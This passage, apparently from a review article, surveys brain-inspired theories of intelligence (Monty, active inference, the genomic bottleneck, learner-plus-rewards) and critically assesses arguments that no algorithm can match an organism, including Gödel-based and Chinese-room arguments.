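Hawkins's group, the Thousand Brains Project, has built a system called Monty on these principles. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested it on 77 simulated household objects. Monty first scanned each object in 14 orientations with a small sensor patch that measures depth, colour and the slope and curvature of the surface. It then had to identify an object and its orientation.

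| Condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise in the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

In the last row, Monty still named nearly three quarters of the objects with all colour differences removed, whereas image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture.

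Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard type of deep network for images. After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50 per cent correctly and a transformer trained from scratch named about 30 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for guessing. A transformer pre-trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their orientation from few examples. When the systems had to learn the 77 objects one at a time, Monty lost very little of what it had learned, while the pre-trained transformer forgot most of it.

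Monty avoids forgetting because it gives each object its own reference frame, so learning about a fork doesn't change what it has stored about a mug. But the computing needed to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned. A system that had learned 10,000 objects would need about 130 times as much computing to recognize each object as one that had learned 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce this by merging models that share parts.

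Training Monty reportedly took about 528 million times less computing than training the pre-trained transformer. That ratio overstates Monty's advantage, because the transformer had learned to sort photographs into more than 21,000 categories. Per category learned, Monty used about two million times less computing. That is still a huge difference, but the transformer's photographs of real scenes are much harder to classify than Monty's single objects on an empty background.

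Monty also had the advantage of three-dimensional geometry that engineers wrote into it, and during training they supplied the identity and orientation of each object it scanned. A robotics program with the same geometry built in might be a fairer rival, but the comparison did not include one.

These results are good evidence that an inductive bias towards shape and location makes learning about objects fast, but much weaker evidence for a theory of intelligence. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the design's founding paper, describes modules that can model objects "at any level of abstraction", and Hawkins thinks people use reference frames even for mathematics and politics. Monty has not demonstrated this kind of abstraction. Leadholm and colleagues list what they had not yet attempted, including moving objects, objects composed of other objects, and actions that change the world.

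Work on some of these has begun. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, extended Monty to objects in motion. Four simulated boxes looked and felt identical but had different weights hidden inside, and the system could identify each one after observing a few throws. It was more reliable with the laws of motion built into the recogniser than with the same laws run as a separate program. But Goria supplied those laws, so the system had to learn only how each box's mass was distributed. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), the team was still debating in January 2026 whether to write a paper about composed objects.

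### Friston: the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that everything a brain does, including perceiving, learning and acting, reduces a quantity called variational free energy. A brain never observes the causes of its sensations directly. It has to guess them, using a model of how causes produce sensations. If $o$ is what the senses deliver, $s$ the hidden cause, $p$ the brain's model and $q$ its current guess about the cause, then

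$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}\right] = -\log_2 p(o) + D\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) \;\ge\; -\log_2 p(o).$$

The term $-\log_2 p(o)$ is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the sensation a low probability. $D$ measures how far the guess is from the best conclusion the model allows. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so the free energy $F$ can't be lower than the surprise. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) explains why this bound is useful. Working out the best conclusion exactly takes too much computing when there are many possible causes, but a brain could lower $F$ by improving its guess step by step.

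Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has rained, and that the street would be wet 90 per cent of the time after rain and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. They then see that the street is wet. Under their beliefs, the probability of this was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise is 1.94 bits. If they keep their old guess of 20 per cent, free energy is 2.69 bits. If they raise it to 69 per cent, the value given by Bayes' rule, free energy falls to its minimum of 1.94 bits.

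The other way to reduce surprise is to act, which Friston calls active inference. An animal's model includes expectations about its own condition, such as being warm and fed, and the animal acts so that what it senses matches them, as when a person who is cold puts on a coat.

An old objection to the free-energy principle is that an animal could minimise surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room. Friston and his colleagues reply that animals expect to eat and move about, so an animal would soon find the room very surprising. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the animal's expectations, which could explain exploring and hiding equally well. The principle makes definite predictions only once someone has specified the model behind those expectations.

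### A principle that fits everything

Friston claims more broadly that any system that stays in a steady state while keeping a boundary between itself and its surroundings will look as if it were minimising free energy. The argument uses statistical physics and applies to cells as well as brains. Friston has said that the free energy principle, like Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, cannot be falsified.

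If so, it sets no limit on machines, because a data centre that keeps its temperature steady and repairs its faults also fits the description. The doorstop in Virgo and colleagues' theorem had a "model" of the door in much the same empty sense. Defenders can fairly reply that stationary action also excludes nothing by itself, and is still useful because physicists apply it to particular systems. But in that case, any limits come from the model of the particular system.

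The physics may also apply less widely than Friston supposed. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied simple linear systems and found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings. Some lasting systems would then fall outside the principle, which would make it less trivial. But it still wouldn't be a test of intelligence, because nobody has shown that the systems it excludes are the unintelligent ones.

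Work that uses active inference to build agents makes more definite claims. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that robots should have a single free-energy objective for perception, learning and control, instead of separate modules and an external reward function. It accepts that conventional designs work well in stable, narrow settings, but calls active inference "a better architectural fit" for robots in changing conditions. This is a claim about which design works better, so it doesn't set a limit on AI.

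### How active-inference agents perform

An active-inference agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and prefers plans with low scores. In the simplest form,

$$\text{score} = -(\text{preference for the expected result}) - (\text{information the plan should bring}).$$

A robot might choose between a familiar lever that it knows gives 1 unit of reward and an unfamiliar lever that it expects to give 0.2. If pulling the familiar lever would bring 0.1 bits of information and pulling the unfamiliar one would bring 2 bits, their scores are −1.1 and −2.2, and the robot tries the unfamiliar lever because its score is lower. Once the robot has learned what that lever does, the information falls to 0.1 bits and the score rises to −0.3, so the robot goes back to the familiar lever. The method therefore produces curiosity that fades as the agent learns.

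*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) reports tests of an agent of this kind on four standard control problems in which reward is rare. The agent started with no knowledge of how its actions affected the world. By its tenth attempt, it kept a pendulum upright 75 per cent of the time, a pole on a moving cart upright 89 per cent of the time, and the tip of a two-jointed arm above a target height 21 per cent of the time. On these three problems it beat four other methods, including one with a curiosity bonus tuned separately for each problem.

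They then removed only the information term. On its tenth attempt, the agent failed to reach the goal in three of the four problems, although an agent that acted at random did reach it. This is good evidence that seeking information matters when reward is rare.

It is weaker evidence for Friston's theory, because reinforcement-learning researchers had already been adding curiosity bonuses to ordinary rewards. Active inference is supposed to remove the need to choose a weight for the bonus, but Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that the scale of the preferences still acts as a weight. In the two-lever example, multiplying the rewards by four changes the scores to −4.1 and −2.8, and the robot never tries the unfamiliar lever. Their agent did manage all four problems with a single scale, whereas the best weight for the bonus varied by problem.

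*AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, describes an agent that divides the screen into objects and learns how they move and collide. The agent outperformed two strong deep-learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF, on ten simple games within 10,000 steps per game. Its makers designed those games around moving objects, which suits the agent's approach, and they say they have not tried it on complicated control tasks.

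In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 19 tasks, designed by other people, in which simulated robots walk, run or handle things. They ranked it against three or four rivals on how fast it learned. Its average rank was between 1.5 and 1.9 in each of three groups of tasks, and the nearest rival's was between 2.0 and 2.5. It took about 12 per cent more computing time than the same agent without the active-inference part. The agent does not calculate expected free energy explicitly, so its success is little evidence of whether brains do. Akgül and colleagues also judge that earlier active-inference work had brought no major practical gains and had mostly rediscovered familiar ways to explore.

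Monty uses a similar method, which its designers took from a different theory. When it can't tell whether an object is a mug or a can, it looks where the two differ most. In one test this raised its accuracy only from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, probably because Monty already had a good rule for following edges and curves. The idea that an intelligent system should choose what to observe thus appears in two rival theories, and an engineer can use it without accepting either.

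### Zador: what fits through the genome

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that AI researchers overrate learning. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches, and a foal can stand within hours of birth, before either has had time to learn much. Zador concludes that most of what animals can do comes from their genes, which evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

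The genes can't contain a full wiring diagram, at least in large animals. A genome would have to specify the target of every connection. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, and each letter of DNA holds 2 bits, so each connection would need about 19 letters.

| | Roundworm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the genome | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Most the genome can hold | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
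| Neurons | 302 | 100 billion |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 100 trillion |
| Bits needed to list the wiring | about 58,000 | about 3,700 trillion |

The worm's genome has room to list the worm's wiring more than 3,000 times. The human genome is too small to list the brain's wiring by a factor of about 600,000, even if it encoded nothing else. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can hold only compact wiring rules, such as "connect each cell in this layer to the nearest cells in the next". He suggests that the bottleneck helps, because a genome with no room for details must keep what is useful in many situations.

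Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit a binary label and trained a small "genome" network to calculate each weight from the labels of the two units it connects. For example, a layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. A genome network with 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output has about 630, so it compresses the layer roughly 1,600-fold. Networks compressed by several orders of magnitude could perform nearly as well before any training of their own as fully trained ones. For complex problems, but not simple ones, compression also helped the networks learn new tasks.

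This shows that a small set of rules can produce a lot of ability, but not that machines need a bottleneck, because a company can copy every weight of a trained model into the next one, which no animal can do for its young. Zador's argument is best read as describing a resource limit, in which a system that starts with little inborn structure will need far more data than an animal does. Training on trillions of words fits that reading, and it also shows that developers can supply that much data, at least where the data exist.

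### Byrnes and Marblestone: a learner and its rewards

The same number can support nearly the opposite conclusion. If the genome is too small to specify most of the brain's connections, perhaps the brain learns them. Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, takes this view in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the neocortex and cerebellum, starts life with nothing useful stored in it and learns from scratch. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains inborn circuits that determine what is good or bad for the animal.

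One difficulty is that genes can't specify which neurons will represent a concept the learner has not formed yet, such as "spider", because that depends on the person's life. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem has its own crude senses and uses them to train predictors inside the learner. Fear of spiders could arise this way.

1. An inborn circuit detects something small scuttling nearby and triggers alarm.
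2. A predictor, which receives signals from the learner, tries to anticipate the alarm. If it closes half of the remaining gap each time, its prediction after three encounters goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.
3. By then the learner has a concept of spiders, and the predictor responds to that concept. The person now feels uneasy on hearing that there is a spider in the bath, although nothing has scuttled.

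Marblestone, a neuroscientist, had made a similar argument with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They proposed that the brain works towards many goals, or "cost functions", that differ between areas and change as a child develops. A newborn's crude preference for face-like patterns, for instance, could supply the examples from which the cortex learns to recognise people. AI developers have mostly used simple goals, such as predicting the next word. If Marblestone and his colleagues are right, the brain is efficient partly because its evolved goals guide what it learns and in what order.

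Byrnes's theory requires a powerful learner and a good set of rewards. This excludes very few designs, because almost every trained network has some goal. He also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and expects it to come from a learner that plans with its own model of the world and keeps changing its weights, as he thinks the cortex does. He doesn't think intelligence requires human rewards, and he worries that an AGI without anything like human social instincts could be just as capable.

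Nobody has built a complete system to this plan, so there are no benchmark results. Some existing systems broadly follow it, such as AlphaZero, which is rewarded for winning, and the small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's preferences. The small model's success shows how much rewards can change behaviour, but people rated its answers for helpfulness, and the training did not give it more knowledge than the larger version.

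A more direct test would give two copies of one learner the same stream of experience. One copy would have a single simple goal, and the other a series of goals modelled on infancy, such as attending to faces, then to voices, then to what adults are looking at. If the second copy learned to talk and cooperate from far less data than the first, the theory would have strong support.

### Where the requirements overlap and conflict

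| Possible requirement | Thousand Brains | Active inference | Genomic bottleneck | Learner plus rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by acting | Essential | Essential | Less important than inheritance | Essential |
| An internal model of the world | Yes, in reference frames | Yes, in terms of probabilities | Partly inherited, as wiring | Yes, in whatever form the learner finds |
| Inborn knowledge | One column design, repeated | Starting expectations and preferences | Most of what an animal can do | Mainly the rewards |
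| A separate reward signal | Not needed to learn models | No, since preferences belong to the model | No firm position | Essential |
| Learning that continues during use | Essential | Essential | Useful, but secondary | Essential |
| Kind of limit | Design | None from the principle alone | Resource | Design |

In all four theories, the system has some kind of model of its world, which is consistent with Richens and colleagues' proof that a capable agent must contain one. Three also require, as Nikolić does, that the system never stop learning from action. A language model with frozen weights meets this requirement poorly, although it can take in new information in context.

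The theories disagree most sharply about rewards. Byrnes thinks a learner without them would have no reason to do one thing over another. Leadholm and colleagues accept that brains use rewards, but they built Monty to learn models without any, and they cite rats that learned the layout of a maze with no food in it. These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because learning a map and deciding where to go are different tasks. Active inference is harder to reconcile with them because it treats a reward as just another expectation. But Nuijten and de Vries built their agent's preferences directly from the reward function, so in practice even these two approaches can be different ways of writing the same formula.

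Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of the cortex's useful wiring exists before experience. Neuroscientists can investigate this, but they would have to separate what genes specify from what the brain learns before birth, since waves of activity pass through the eye's nerve cells well before the eye can see.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks copying the mind is the wrong way to choose an AI design. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that use computing power, namely search and learning, work best in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built in what they knew about the task or how people think about it. This helped for a while and was satisfying, but simpler programs that used much more computing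 power later outperformed these systems.

Sutton's reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a clever design at first works as well as a plain method given ten times the computing, but only the plain method improves with more computing. If the computing a given budget buys doubles every two years, the plain method will catch up in under seven years. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods by which a system can discover them for itself.

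This argument counts most heavily against Zador's inborn wiring and Monty's built-in geometry, and less against the other two, since gathering information and learning from reward are general methods. Sutton's own field borrowed from psychology, and one of its algorithms closely matches the activity of dopamine neurons. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he also criticised today's language models for learning to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, a complaint that Hawkins would share.

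The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that AI still relied on human ingenuity. The designers of the networks that transformed computer vision built in the idea that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to the enormous cost of relying on more computation instead. Sutton's followers can reply that vision transformers have much less of that idea about objects built in and still do very well after enough training.

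Leadholm and colleagues' comparison partly supports both sides. The transformer trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the household objects about as well as Monty, though its design used no reference frames and no theory of the cortex. It needed vastly more computing, however, and remained worse at judging the objects' orientation. Sutton would expect the gap in judging orientation to close with more data and a larger network. To test whether built-in geometry is a lasting advantage, someone would have to train both designs on steadily larger budgets and see whether the transformer overtakes Monty.

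## Judging arguments that no algorithm can match an organism

Hawkins, Friston, Zador and Byrnes disagree about what a machine needs to be intelligent, but their theories all allow for an intelligent machine that runs on an ordinary computer. Some researchers argue that such a machine is impossible because organisms can do something that no algorithm can, whatever its design or size.

A sound proof that no algorithm can match an organism would settle the question. If any premise is false, the proof fails, though the limit might still exist for some other reason. An algorithm here means any procedure that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could carry out. Every ordinary program, including a neural network, is an algorithm by this definition.

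### Uses that nobody could list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) bases its argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to an agent with goals. A step lets someone climb, and a locked door prevents them from entering. People constantly find new affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place, although nobody made any of these things for mending ceilings.

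The argument has four steps.

1. A generally intelligent agent must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and there is no general way to deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations, called its ontology.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a truly new use, so AGI is impossible "in the current algorithmic frame".

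The claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object is plausible. An engine block drives a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can infer that it will crack a coconut from knowing that it makes a good paperweight. A planning program could work this out if programmers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues point out that the programmers would then have already supplied the discovery.

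These arguments are weakest in their claim about what algorithms can do, because a program may be able to find things that nobody could have listed beforehand. Turing's halting problem provides an example. No program can sort all programs in advance into those that eventually stop and those that run forever, but a simple program can find every one that stops by running them. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and records each program that stops.

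A robot could discover uses in the same way. Suppose it has 20 objects, including an engine block and a supply of coconuts that counts as one object, and it can bring any object against any other in 10 ways, such as pressing, scraping or striking. That makes 20 × 19 × 10 = 3,800 possible actions. The robot has no list of uses, so it tries each action and checks whether a coconut has opened. At one action a minute, it will have tried striking a coconut against the engine block within 64 hours.

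Roli and colleagues object that real problems take several steps, and that a robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer until it succeeds. They call such a search "blind luck". The objection has some merit, since 3,800 actions make about 14 million pairs, and at two minutes a pair, trying them all would take 55 years. But this only concerns how long the search takes. If luck can find the use, an algorithm can find it too. A robot also doesn't have to search blindly. If its experience with other objects let it rule out 99 of every 100 actions, 38 would remain, and it could try all 1,444 pairs in about two days.

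They could reply that the robot's movements and sensors were fixed from the start, so everything it finds was already implicit in its ontology. They make a similar claim about deep learning, that the training and the algorithm implicitly set the ontology. But in that sense a person's discoveries are implicit too, because everyone cracks coconuts with the same few hundred muscles. A typewriter's fixed set of keys isn't a list of the books someone could write on it. If "ontology" covers everything a program could ever represent, the premise is true but rules nothing out. The premise is false for programs that learn if the word covers only the concepts that programmers wrote in.

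The best evidence for the argument comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers let small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs in a simulation called Avida have evolved into parasites and predators, but Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity. That fits their claim, but a simpler explanation is that the simulated worlds are small and contain little to discover. Their other main example is mathematical insight, which they say is not algorithmic. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is strong evidence against that.

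The biological part of the argument concerns goals. An organism's parts produce and maintain one another, and the organism has to keep acting to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so Roli and colleagues conclude that it cannot want anything and has no way to tell which of an object's properties are relevant. But even if only living things have goals of their own, a goal that someone else supplies is enough to make some properties relevant, and a robot told to open coconuts can learn which objects open them.

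Roli and colleagues make two concessions that weaken their case for a limit on AI. They accept that programs can model many of the things an organism does, and that someone can always extend a model to include a behaviour it left out. They also describe as "quite serious" the objection that experiments might not be able to distinguish real agency from a good algorithmic imitation. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but an AI that no experiment could distinguish from an organism would have matched the organism's performance.

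Jaeger continued the argument in a 2023 paper, where he called AI "algorithmic mimicry" and concluded that true AGI was extremely unlikely in the current framework, which is a weaker claim than impossibility. In 2024, he and several colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, argued that an organism must decide what is relevant before it can apply any rule, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. This does seem to create a regress, since a rule for finding what is relevant would need another rule for when to apply it. But the regress can end in a mechanism that works without a further rule. An animal does not choose the brain it is born with, and it need not consult a rule before using it. Trained weights could play the same part in a machine.

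### A nervous system too complex to model

In 2022, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book-length case against AGI. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) is longer but keeps the same core argument. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out the first edition's version step by step. A slightly shortened form follows.

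1. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate this system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to model because their behaviour can depend on their whole history, because averages over time or space lose essential information about them, and because any approximate model will drift away from the real system exponentially fast.

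A one-line formula shows how quickly this can happen. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeat. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.300 gives about 0.04, while 0.301 gives about 0.62. An error of 0.001 in the starting value has made the forecast useless. Yet the two sequences typically have similar long-run statistics, with each spending a third of its time below 0.25.

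A brain is far harder to model than this formula, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that a brain has such stable averages. The example still shows that predicting a system and building another of its kind are different tasks. A weather simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of the next one. Likewise, an AGI would only have to say something sensible itself, without predicting what any particular person will say.

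Rapaport therefore attacks the claim that emulation is the only way. AI researchers mostly want a system whose abilities fall within the human range, which is wide. People also act on incomplete models of the world, since nobody could take in everything. A balloonist, for example, doesn't need to calculate the motion of every atom of gas in the balloon. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement.

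Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot" in the claim about mathematics: that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully, and that no method of doing so could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and offer the halting problem as an example, but they give no comparable proof. Instead they examine existing methods and find them inadequate, often with phrases such as "any known type". They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said this revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus. That may be true, but the invention of calculus shows that major revolutions in mathematics can happen.

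Even the claim about known methods is open to dispute. Rapaport notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic. Their examples of systems that defy full analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which engineers have built many times. Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there.

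The first edition also made a testable claim. Landgrebe and Smith held that mastery of language was necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data a neural network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the book. Language models still make mistakes, but developers did collect enough text to train networks that can converse about almost anything, and they did it without a model of the nervous system.

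### Learning human behaviour from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start from the opposite assumption. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They claim to prove that nobody could find it by machine learning in any realistic time. This is a resource limit, but because it is supposed to hold for every possible learning method, it would be almost as final as a strict one.

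They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ binary digits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 4 are human-like, it is 0.4 per cent. The extra term $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of $1/n$. With $\epsilon = 1/n^2$ and $n = 100$, a success rate of 0.41 per cent would be enough. The method also doesn't have to succeed every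 time.

van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their argument that it is intractable has four steps.

1. To build a human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer must solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could also solve a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, as follows from a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.
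4. No efficient method for building a human-like AI by machine learning therefore exists.

"Intractable" means that the time needed to solve a problem grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size $n = 100$, $n^3$ is one million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The result depends on the assumption, which most computer scientists accept, that a large family of problems called NP-hard has no efficient solution.

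In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers. They are promised that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. A good learning method would make this easy. They could train it on some of the questions and test it on 1,000 new ones. Coin tossing would get about 500 right and very rarely more than 550, so a score of 600 would show that the perfect program exists.

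Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the argument uses "AI-by-Learning" in two senses. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on data about people, but a method that solves Perfect-vs-Chance must work on data from any source that a fast program could simulate. A method could do the first without being able to do the second. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the things no efficient method can learn.

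The sources covered by the theorem can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn from. Suppose each answer comes from scrambling the question with a secret key of 100 binary digits. The theorem covers this case because a fast program can produce the data. If the cipher is good, a learner can do little better than try the roughly $10^{30}$ possible keys. Human behaviour has much more helpful structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure can succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail.

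Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would apply to image recognition, because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. It would even imply that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the data to sources that a fast program can simulate, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this point. The restriction does not repair the proof, because the cipher meets it. A better answer might be that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ciphers, so human behaviour contains the hard cases too. Guerzhoy finds this doubtful. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, the task may become easy. If the data omit both those steps and the key, the task is hard, but no other person could do it either, so failing at it would not make a machine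 less than human.

Language models are another difficulty for the conclusion. Predicting the next word that a person wrote is a case of learning human behaviour from examples. With 50,000 words to choose from, random guessing is right 0.002 per cent of the time, and a model that was right once in ten tries would be right 5,000 times as often. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that today's systems are "decoys", which seem human only in tests that are not rigorous and are wrong in exponentially many situations. But even a very good system can be wrong in exponentially many situations. If there are $2^{100}$ possible situations, a system that is wrong in one per cent of them is wrong in about $10^{28}$.

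The theorem also concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, so it can't be used to predict how complex a situation must be before a given system starts to fail. It covers only imitation of human behaviour, whereas AlphaZero became better than people at chess without learning from their games or playing like them. Guerzhoy is careful not to claim that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently. Nobody has proved that, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that AGI is not a mathematical certainty.

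### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose based their arguments on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ that the system cannot prove. Roughly, $G$ states that the system does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

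1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove its sentence $G$.
3. The mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
4. The mathematician's reasoning is therefore not equivalent to $F$, or to any other formal system.

The doubtful premise is that the mathematician can see that $G$ is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can usually prove this too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician would have to know that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ is supposed to describe everything the mathematician would ever accept as proved. Nobody has such a description of their own reasoning, let alone a proof that it is consistent, and good mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves.

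The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point in 1962 with a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, while Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that other people's minds work on different principles from his.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not identify a useful task at which machines must fail. A program that cannot prove $G$ can still prove many other theorems. It can also take $G$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system will have a new unprovable sentence, but the program can add that as an axiom too.

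### The Chinese room

John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, supports a short argument.

1. A program works only by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. A mind understands what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce understanding.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

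The Chinese room is meant to establish the third premise. The usual reply is that the person is like a computer's processor, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

Intuitions about Searle's Chinese room are hard to trust because the story leaves out the scale of the computation. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the person in the room would need over 6,000 years to produce each one. Few people have clear intuitions about whether such a process could understand anything. The scale is a reason to doubt Searle's conclusion but does not refute it, and philosophers still disagree.

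The dispute makes no difference to limits on what AI can do. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he is asking whether good answers require understanding. His conclusion therefore allows a program to diagnose diseases, prove theorems or outperform people at everything else without understanding any of it. Searle also did not deny that machines can think, and Rapaport quotes his remark that our bodies and brains are themselves machines. Nikolić uses the Chinese room to support the need for a third traverse, but to derive a limit on performance, he would also need the premise that some tasks are impossible without understanding.

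### Which arguments depend on biology

| Argument | Biological premise | Logical or mathematical premise |
|---|---|---|
| Roli and colleagues | Only self-maintaining organisms have goals of their own | Algorithms can only make deductions from a fixed ontology |
| Landgrebe and Smith | The nervous system is a complex system, and AGI must emulate it | Mathematics cannot predict such systems |
| van Rooij and colleagues | None | Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable |
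| Lucas and Penrose | None | Gödel's theorem |
| Searle | Brains cause understanding (not needed for the argument above) | Symbols alone do not produce meaning |

Gödel's theorem and the theorem about Perfect-vs-Chance are sound, but they apply to any system that computes. Anyone who uses them to separate people from machines has to add a claim about people, such as that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be consistent, or that human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. These added claims fail or lack support.

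The biological arguments begin with real differences between organisms and computers, but it is hard to show that differences in how they work must lead to differences in what they can do. *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (Deery, 2020) makes a more cautious argument than most. Survival needs shape the intelligence of every natural species, and Deery argues that researchers cannot "currently" give machines a suitable equivalent. This claim concerns present methods and animal-like intelligence, so it leaves open how capable a different kind of intelligence could become.

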